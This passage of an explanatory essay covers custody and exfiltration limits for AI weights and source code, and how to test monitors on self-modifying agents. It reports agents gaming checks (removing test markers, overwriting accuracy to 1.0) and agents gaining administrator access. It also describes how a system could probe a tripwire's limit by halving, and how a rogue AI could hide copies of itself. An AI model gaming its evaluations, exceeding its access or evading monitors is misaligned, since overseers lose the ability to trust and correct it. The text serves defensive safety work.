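4. If they match, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read.

If the approved software includes the tripwire's monitor, a machine without the monitor can't decrypt the weights. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't run the model without the key. But a machine that already has the key can keep using it after the server stops responding, so the key has to expire and the machine has to erase it on time.

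Current hardware doesn't fully support this. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on the computer's main processor, and that chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. An attacker might also leak data by combining individually permitted operations. Hardware security features take years to develop, so a company has to ask for them long before it needs them.

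### Eleven days for the weights, fifty seconds for the source

A limit on outgoing data can still work after an intruder has defeated the other controls. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have taken more than that. The time a theft takes is the size of the stolen data divided by the permitted rate. At one megabyte a second, a trillion weights of one byte each (a million megabytes) would take 11.6 days to leave, while 50 megabytes of source code would take 50 seconds.

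A thief trying to hide among ordinary traffic might use only 1% of the permitted rate. Stealing the weights would then take more than three years, but stealing the source would still take only 83 minutes.

A thief may also accept a less precise copy of the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that compression to about one bit per weight is feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. A trillion weights would then fit in 125 gigabytes, and the thief could copy them out in about 1.4 days.

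To be safe, the limit has to be lower than the size of the smallest useful copy divided by the time it takes to notice and stop a theft. OpenAI needed 23 days from its first alert to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Keeping a 125-gigabyte copy from getting out within 23 days requires a limit of about 63 kilobytes a second. At four bytes a token, that is enough for about 300 agents each writing 50 tokens a second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests fitting in more agents by compressing their output, because text shrinks much more than weights usually do. If compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, the same limit would serve about 3,000 agents, but the source could still be copied out in 13 minutes.

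A limit on outgoing data therefore protects large weight files but does almost nothing for the source code. In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" but expected them to eventually make it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed. The limits had already forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intrusions. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, and accept that it works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. The limit also has to cover all exits together, and it doesn't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building.

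*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends requiring every message that leaves the machines running a model to match an incoming request. This prevents the system from starting to send data on its own. It could still send data in reply to an outside accomplice's request, so the paper combines the rule with traffic monitoring and identity checks on users.

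### What the source needs instead

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, examine how companies could protect the know-how behind their models, including the code that contains it. They find that this know-how lacks a natural "size defense". Code sits on developers' drives and in documents and collaboration tools, and an important idea may be short enough to mention at a party.

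Their main remedy is to divide the material into compartments and give people access only to the parts their work requires. If ten teams each hold a tenth of the 50 megabytes, a thief who breaks into one team's machines gets 5 megabytes that probably won't run on their own. Stricter levels add monitoring of insiders, a ban on removable drives, secure deletion, copies that expire and two-person access to the most sensitive material. The strictest level includes living quarters on site and travel restrictions. The 20 experts who took part in the study disagreed about whether such measures would be worth the disruption.

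Compartments work less well against the system itself. A self-modifying program must read its source to rewrite it, so it is an insider with access to everything it may edit. The builder can still keep the kernel's source and all passwords away from it, which makes a copy of the editable part less useful elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a distinct form of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

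The harm from a leak depends on what the source code does. A thief who steals training code must still pay for the computing to train a model, but one who steals an agent's harness may be able to run it within minutes on any suitable model.

### Logging and destroying copies

For each copy, the log should record who made it, why, where it is and when it must be destroyed. The log also needs protection, because an intruder who can edit it can remove the evidence of a copy. RAND recommends logging all sensitive interactions with the weights and, for stronger protection, securing the logs in hardware.

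Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where the file is, and the data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. A more reliable method is to encrypt each copy with its own key and destroy the key when the copy is no longer needed. The copy is then unreadable wherever it is, even on a tape in a vault. This fails if somebody has kept the key or a decrypted version, and nobody can rule that out by checking logs.

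### Five security levels, and where companies stand

RAND's 2024 report sorts protection for weights into five levels, based on which attackers a system could probably withstand. The table gives an example control for each level. The last example comes from the draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Level | Attackers | A control that affects copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an audit trail |
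| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, and interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level groups | Hardware limits on output, and computing on protected data where available |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | No connection to outside networks |

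Many companies have since adopted policies on the subject. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 11 policies that covered weight security. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

Anthropic's 2025 protections included more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or related jobs. The protections were designed to resist criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that specifically targeted the company or "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. A self-modifying system that runs on those weights is in much the same position as a sophisticated insider. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary that predates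 Anthropic's 2026 policy, reported that only Anthropic aimed to eventually protect its weights from states, and expressed doubt that it was on track.

Assessments from 2026 still find large gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* says that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the companies' security is roughly at SL3. It also cites a report that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. Using a model is less serious than taking its weights, but the case shows how a partner's access can undermine a company's controls.

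SL5 is still a plan, and the non-profit task force drafting the standard wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The draft borrows from US government rules for secure facilities, but it doesn't settle whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

### A network that runs only approved versions

A series of essays posted on LessWrong in 2018 proposes extending custody to the world's computers. The essays describe the internet as it was in 2013. They present a scenario in which a group of self-improving AIs agree to improve more slowly than they could, and to act together against any AI that breaks the agreement.

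*Environments for killing AIs* (2013) explains why securing every copy would fail on an ordinary internet. A hunted AI could scatter encrypted copies of itself through file-sharing archives or hide one inside a pirated program that people want to keep. It could also pay an unsuspecting person to store disks and run them later. Even the AI wouldn't know where all its copies were, so capturing it wouldn't produce a complete list of them.

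The essay proposes treating every AI as rogue unless it keeps itself readable. An AI may change only as fast as a program called the Monitor can understand the changes, so the rate limit isn't fixed. *Trustworthy Computing*, a later essay in the series, describes how an AI would join the network. The AI writes a transparent version of itself for its Monitor to read. If the Monitor approves, a simple program called the Gateway, which controls the network's computers, launches that version. Each Monitor has a limited life, and a more capable one replaces it before it expires.

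A Watcher looks for AIs running outside the network. *Environments for killing AIs* estimates that a Watcher would have to cover about a million "serious devices", counting the linked computers of an office or campus as one. But a rogue AI might discover how to use its hardware a thousand times as efficiently, and could then match the rest of the world with about a thousandth of the world's computing power. *Trustworthy Computing* therefore requires the Gateway to control all the computers such a program runs on, or at least some resource it can't do without.

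One commenter objected that, by the essay's own account, a hunted AI would find another way back online. The essay's plan is only to starve a rogue of resources so that the others improve faster. To do this, the group may need a program called the Sheriff, which improves itself until it can defeat the rogue. *Trustworthy Computing* admits that the Sheriff might become too complex for anyone to check, and relies on the Sheriff's task being short and narrow.

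The largest models of 2026 need specialised chips and huge weight files, so copies of them could run unnoticed in fewer places than the programs described in these essays. A key server that unlocks weights only on verified machines works like a small Gateway for one company, but it can't prevent a different system from running on someone else's chips.

### How many backups to keep

Every backup protects against loss but gives a thief another target. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance a year of being destroyed by accident and a 1% chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent.

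| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that at least one is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 3% |
| 10 | 1 in 10^20 | 9.6% |

With these invented figures, a fourth copy adds nearly a percentage point to the risk of theft and almost no protection against loss. Real accidents are less independent. One fire or mistaken command can destroy several copies, so the backups should be in different places and under separate controls. Encryption allows more backups at less risk, but the builder then has to decide how many copies of the keys to keep.

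The tripwire also needs some old copies: a fixed version for measuring drift, a reviewed version to restore, and snapshots for investigators. These can stay encrypted and offline until somebody needs them. A version that the builder froze because it was dangerous is harder to handle, since investigators may need to run it in isolation but nobody should run it anywhere else. The builder could keep one or two encrypted copies, split the key between two people, and destroy the rest.

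### Weights that anyone can download

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them, and a leak can have the same effect as publication. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model or build a self-modifying agent around it without a monitor, and the developer can't recall the downloaded copies or freeze machines other than its own.

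A builder can still put a tripwire on a system that uses a published model, but can't rely on the size of the weights to slow a thief, who can download the original model and steal only the changes. At two bytes a number, a rank-1 adapter of 10,000 numbers takes up 20 kilobytes, which could be copied out in about a third of a second even under the limit of 63 kilobytes a second.

Before publishing a model's source and weights, a developer has to judge what the model could do if someone let it modify itself without any tripwire.

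## Testing whether the tripwire would work

If a tripwire has never halted anything, its log looks the same whether it works or is broken. The builder can test it by planting changes that should trigger it.

### Planting changes on purpose

The tests run on an isolated copy of the system, where testers deliberately introduce changes. These changes should vary in size and speed, because a limit that detects a sudden burst of changes can miss a gradual one. Each change should test a particular part of the tripwire.

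| Planted change | What it tests | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 600 small edits within an hour | The rate limit | No halt, or a halt well past the limit |
| Computing per task grows by 1% at each of 100 steps | The limit on total change | No halt by step 41, if the limit is 50% |
| One reversed sign in a scoring function | The behavioural tests | No alarm from any measure |
| A lasting note that makes the agent end every reply with the same word | Coverage of memory | No record of the new note |
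| A script that starts a harmless program on a second machine | The freeze | The program outlives the halt |
| Readings that stop arriving, or repeat one value | The monitor's own health | The system keeps its permission to run |
| A registered clean-up that touches every file | False alarms | A halt |

For each trial, the team records whether the tripwire acted, how long the last process took to stop, and how far the system had changed by then. Staff on call shouldn't know when a trial is coming, and some trials should happen at night. Each trial continues through the restart. The team counts any processes still running after the freeze, restores the version its restart rules call for, and checks the fingerprint to confirm that the planted change is gone.

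Each planted edit also needs a harmless counterpart. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, built such a test from the recorded changes of three self-improving systems. The model GPT-5.6 Sol inserted one to five pairs of edits into each recorded change. One edit in each pair broke an integrity rule, for example by overwriting an agent's accuracy with 1.0 before saving it. The other edit served the same apparent purpose in the same place without breaking a rule. Language models then searched the changes for tampering.

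| Auditing model | Tampering found | Harmless twins flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The small Qwen model flags almost everything, but without the twins it would look nearly as good as the best auditors at a seventieth of the price. Even Luna's 6.3% false-alarm rate is high when tampering is rare. If one edit in 100 were tampering, about nine in ten of Luna's flags would be false.

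The builder needs to run the final test on changes that weren't used to set the limit, because a limit adjusted until it catches one set of changes will look better on that set than on others. Self-improving agents show the same effect. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming tasks. Its best version solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that had guided the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent had scored about 14% on both.

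### What sixty successes prove

Suppose the tripwire misses a fraction m of some kind of change. The chance that it catches n of them in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect record still allows, at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

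For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is close enough. A single miss in 60 trials raises the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%.

The trials have to be independent. If the monitor always gives the same answer to the same input, running one edit 60 times on the same snapshot counts as one trial. The bound applies only to the mix of changes that the team planted. If the 60 trials are spread evenly over six kinds of change, each kind gets only ten, so the tripwire could still be missing a quarter of any one kind.

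After 60 trials, the team can also be 95% confident that at least 95% of halts of that kind will take no longer than the slowest of the 60. The slowest time is more useful than the average when the rate of change doubles every few minutes.

Testing for false alarms takes longer. To show with 95% confidence that false halts happen at most once a year, the team needs three years of normal operation without one. It can save time by replaying old records through the monitor. At 1,000 checks a day, three years come to about 1.1 million checks, though neighbouring checks that share data provide less evidence than independent ones.

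### The kinds of change nobody planted

This arithmetic covers only the kinds of change planted in the test. Suppose those kinds make up 80% of all dangerous changes, and the tripwire misses 5% of them but every change of any other kind. Its overall miss rate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24%. More trials of the planted kinds can't bring that rate below 20%. The 80% is invented, and no builder can measure the real share, because that would take a complete list of dangerous changes.

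In one small example, an agent of the Infinity Machine wrote a scoring range the wrong way round, and three checks missed the error. Ganesan's kernel ran the scoring program on at least four cases with known outcomes, a second agent tried to construct invalid solutions that the program would accept, and a third agent checked the final result without seeing the program.

The builder can widen the range of test changes by having people who didn't design the monitor invent them. When Wang and colleagues used Luna to audit the published records of several self-improving systems, 30% of the findings for the Darwin Gödel Machine concerned how it recorded results, while 59% of those for a successor called Hyperagents concerned how it evaluated them. A test set modelled on one of these systems would have prepared a monitor poorly for the other. Using one family of models both to plant changes and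 to detect them carries a similar risk, since the models detecting changes may miss the same possibilities as the models planting them.

Test results also go out of date as the system changes. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines one version of this problem, in which the rules about what an agent may do change after it passes an evaluation. A builder should repeat the tests with planted changes after any large modification, including one that people approved.

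### A system that can affect its own monitor

The tests so far assume that the monitor's readings are accurate. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by removing markers that a check relied on, without fixing the fault the check measured. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent and told it not to change the markers. This kind of cheating was more common when they didn't hide the code, so hiding it reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

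Later systems protect their checks in different ways. The Infinity Machine's kernel records tool calls itself, so its scoring doesn't depend on the agent's own record. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system rewrite the procedure by which it modifies itself, but reserves a separate set of test tasks for the final evaluation. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve too, but adopts a new one only after comparing it with correct answers obtained independently of any evaluator. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part that the system can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest, which is close to a tripwire in a kernel.

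The audit by Wang and colleagues suggests the problem is common. Luna reported at least one case of tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds of self-modification and 73.6% of Hyperagents' rounds. Zhang and colleagues had seen no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. These findings can both be right because Wang and colleagues count any edit that breaks an integrity rule as tampering, whatever the reason for it.

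Some of the findings are probably false alarms. If a round contains ten harmless edits and Luna wrongly flags each with a probability of 6.3%, it has a 48% chance of flagging at least one. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample by hand, but the real records have no verified answers to compare with. It is still worrying that, in both systems, some findings from the first ten rounds were present in the final agent, after 80 to 100 rounds. The fixed version that a builder keeps for comparison should therefore date from before the first round.

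To test for interference, the team can list every reading the monitor uses and determine whether the system could have written it. It can then give another model the same permissions as the system and reward it for making a large change without causing a halt. A system that remembers being halted, and can choose the size of its next change, could also use the halts to find the tripwire's limit. By halving the range each time, it could locate a limit anywhere between 1 and 50,000 in 16 attempts. Rolling back the system's memory removes what it learned, but the developers still remember the halts. *The Self-Improvement Problem* argues more generally that replacing proof with search doesn't escape the limits of evaluation if the process proposing changes can adapt to the evaluator.

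### Yudkowsky and Gwern on fallback safeguards

If no test can show that a tripwire is reliable, its value depends on what it adds to other safeguards. Yudkowsky and the essayist Gwern argued about this on LessWrong in 2013 or earlier. When someone asked what the backup plan was if a proof of an AI's safety turned out to be wrong, Gwern proposed many levels of security, including triggers that would signal a fault in the AI's goals.

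Yudkowsky's reply has five steps:

1. The makers must be able to describe some behaviour in advance, and seeing it must make a serious failure likely enough to justify a shutdown.
2. The check must survive the AI's changes to itself. That requires an AI whose own goals favour being suspended and examined when the behaviour appears, and he considered how to build one a hard open problem.
3. People can write only some warning signs into code, and watching for the others has limits too.
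4. Such checks are therefore fallbacks. They can reveal that the main approach to safety has failed, early enough to abandon it.
5. They can't rescue that approach. He thought it suicidal to detect a problem, correct it and declare the AI back on track.

Gwern assumed that any layer can fail, including the proof. To cause harm, the AI has to get past all of them, which is less likely than getting past any single one. Gwern concluded that each layer adds some safety unless the layers' failures coincide perfectly or adding a layer weakens the others.

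Another participant thought the first exception almost certainly applied, because an AI smarter than people would find a single weakness that nobody had imagined. Gwern objected that this credited the AI with magical powers. Someone else pointed out that several layers could be safer than one but still not safe enough to justify building the system.

That last observation removes much of the disagreement. Gwern was comparing a system with extra layers to the same system without them, while Yudkowsky was asking whether the layers could make an unsound design acceptable. Yudkowsky's second step is also less pressing for the agents of 2026 than for the AI he had in mind, since a builder can use access rights to keep a check in place without the agent's agreement. But OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a server in July 2026, so access rights can fail too.

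### When two layers fail together

The size of Gwern's benefit depends on how often the layers fail together. Suppose a tripwire and a human review each miss 10% of dangerous changes. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 10%, or 1%. Now suppose that a common cause, such as a falsified log that both rely on, defeats both 5% of the time. The joint miss rate can't then be below 5%, however well they work otherwise. If their remaining misses are independent, it is

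0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 5.3%

where 0.0526 is the miss rate that each layer needs in the other cases to reach 10% overall. A third layer with the same weakness lowers the result only to about 5.0%. Three independent layers would have brought it to 0.1%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that everyone recommends layered safeguards without saying how much each layer reduces risk. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) includes a calculation in which independent techniques reduce the chance of failure to one in ten billion. It also notes that all safety techniques depend on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the code and the machines that run it. If one such bottleneck defeats every technique once in a thousand cases, the real risk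 is at least ten million times the calculated one.

A builder can estimate how often both layers miss the same change by running them on the same set of planted changes. If each layer misses 20 out of 200 and the misses are independent, about two changes should get past both, so ten would suggest a common cause. The builder can then look for what the layers share, such as a clock, an administrator password, a log or an underlying model. The estimate may not hold for changes nobody planted. A very capable system might also look for a weakness the layers share, so shared misses could be more common than the tests show.

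### Discarding a version or patching it

Yudkowsky's objection to correcting a problem and carrying on can be put into numbers. Suppose a team creates 1,000 versions of a system, of which 200 are dangerous, and the tripwire catches 160 of the dangerous ones with no false alarms. If the team discards those 160, it runs 840 versions, of which 40 are dangerous:

40 / 840 ≈ 4.8%

Suppose the team instead patches each halted version until it passes, and the patches remove whatever triggered the tripwire but leave the danger. All 1,000 versions then run, and 200 of them (20%) are dangerous, the same share as with no tripwire. The team may also feel safer because every version has passed.

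Some patches will fix the real fault. If half do, the dangerous share is 12%. To match the 4.8% that discarding gives, the patches would have to fix more than 95% of the dangerous versions that the tripwire caught.

An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, makes the same argument about training. In its example, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned AI, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If developers discard each model that fails and try another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they train against the test instead, the chance probably stays near 10%, because a misaligned model needs only a small adjustment to pass. The post compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One surprises strangers by asking them to translate a phrase.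 The other first puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so people who don't speak French can look it up.

Discarding works this well only if each new version is independent of the discarded ones. A commenter pointed out that training ideas may succeed or fail together, and if none of them works, every model that passes is misaligned. The same concern applies to a self-modifying system, because a version restored from last week's snapshot may have the same tendency that produced the halted one. Repeated halts after fresh starts are therefore evidence against the whole design, and Yudkowsky saw providing such evidence as the use of a tripwire.

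Another commenter disputed the sharp distinction between training and validation, because both affect which models developers keep. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures of alignment are better used in training and others kept out of it. The measures developers leave out of training determine how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

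A team that has to repair halted versions rather than discard them can keep a second check that plays no part in the repair. If the second check also catches 80% of dangerous versions without false alarms, independently of the first, and the team discards whatever it catches, the dangerous share falls from 20% back to 4.8%. If the team instead patches those versions until they pass, the second check becomes part of the repair and the share returns to 20%.
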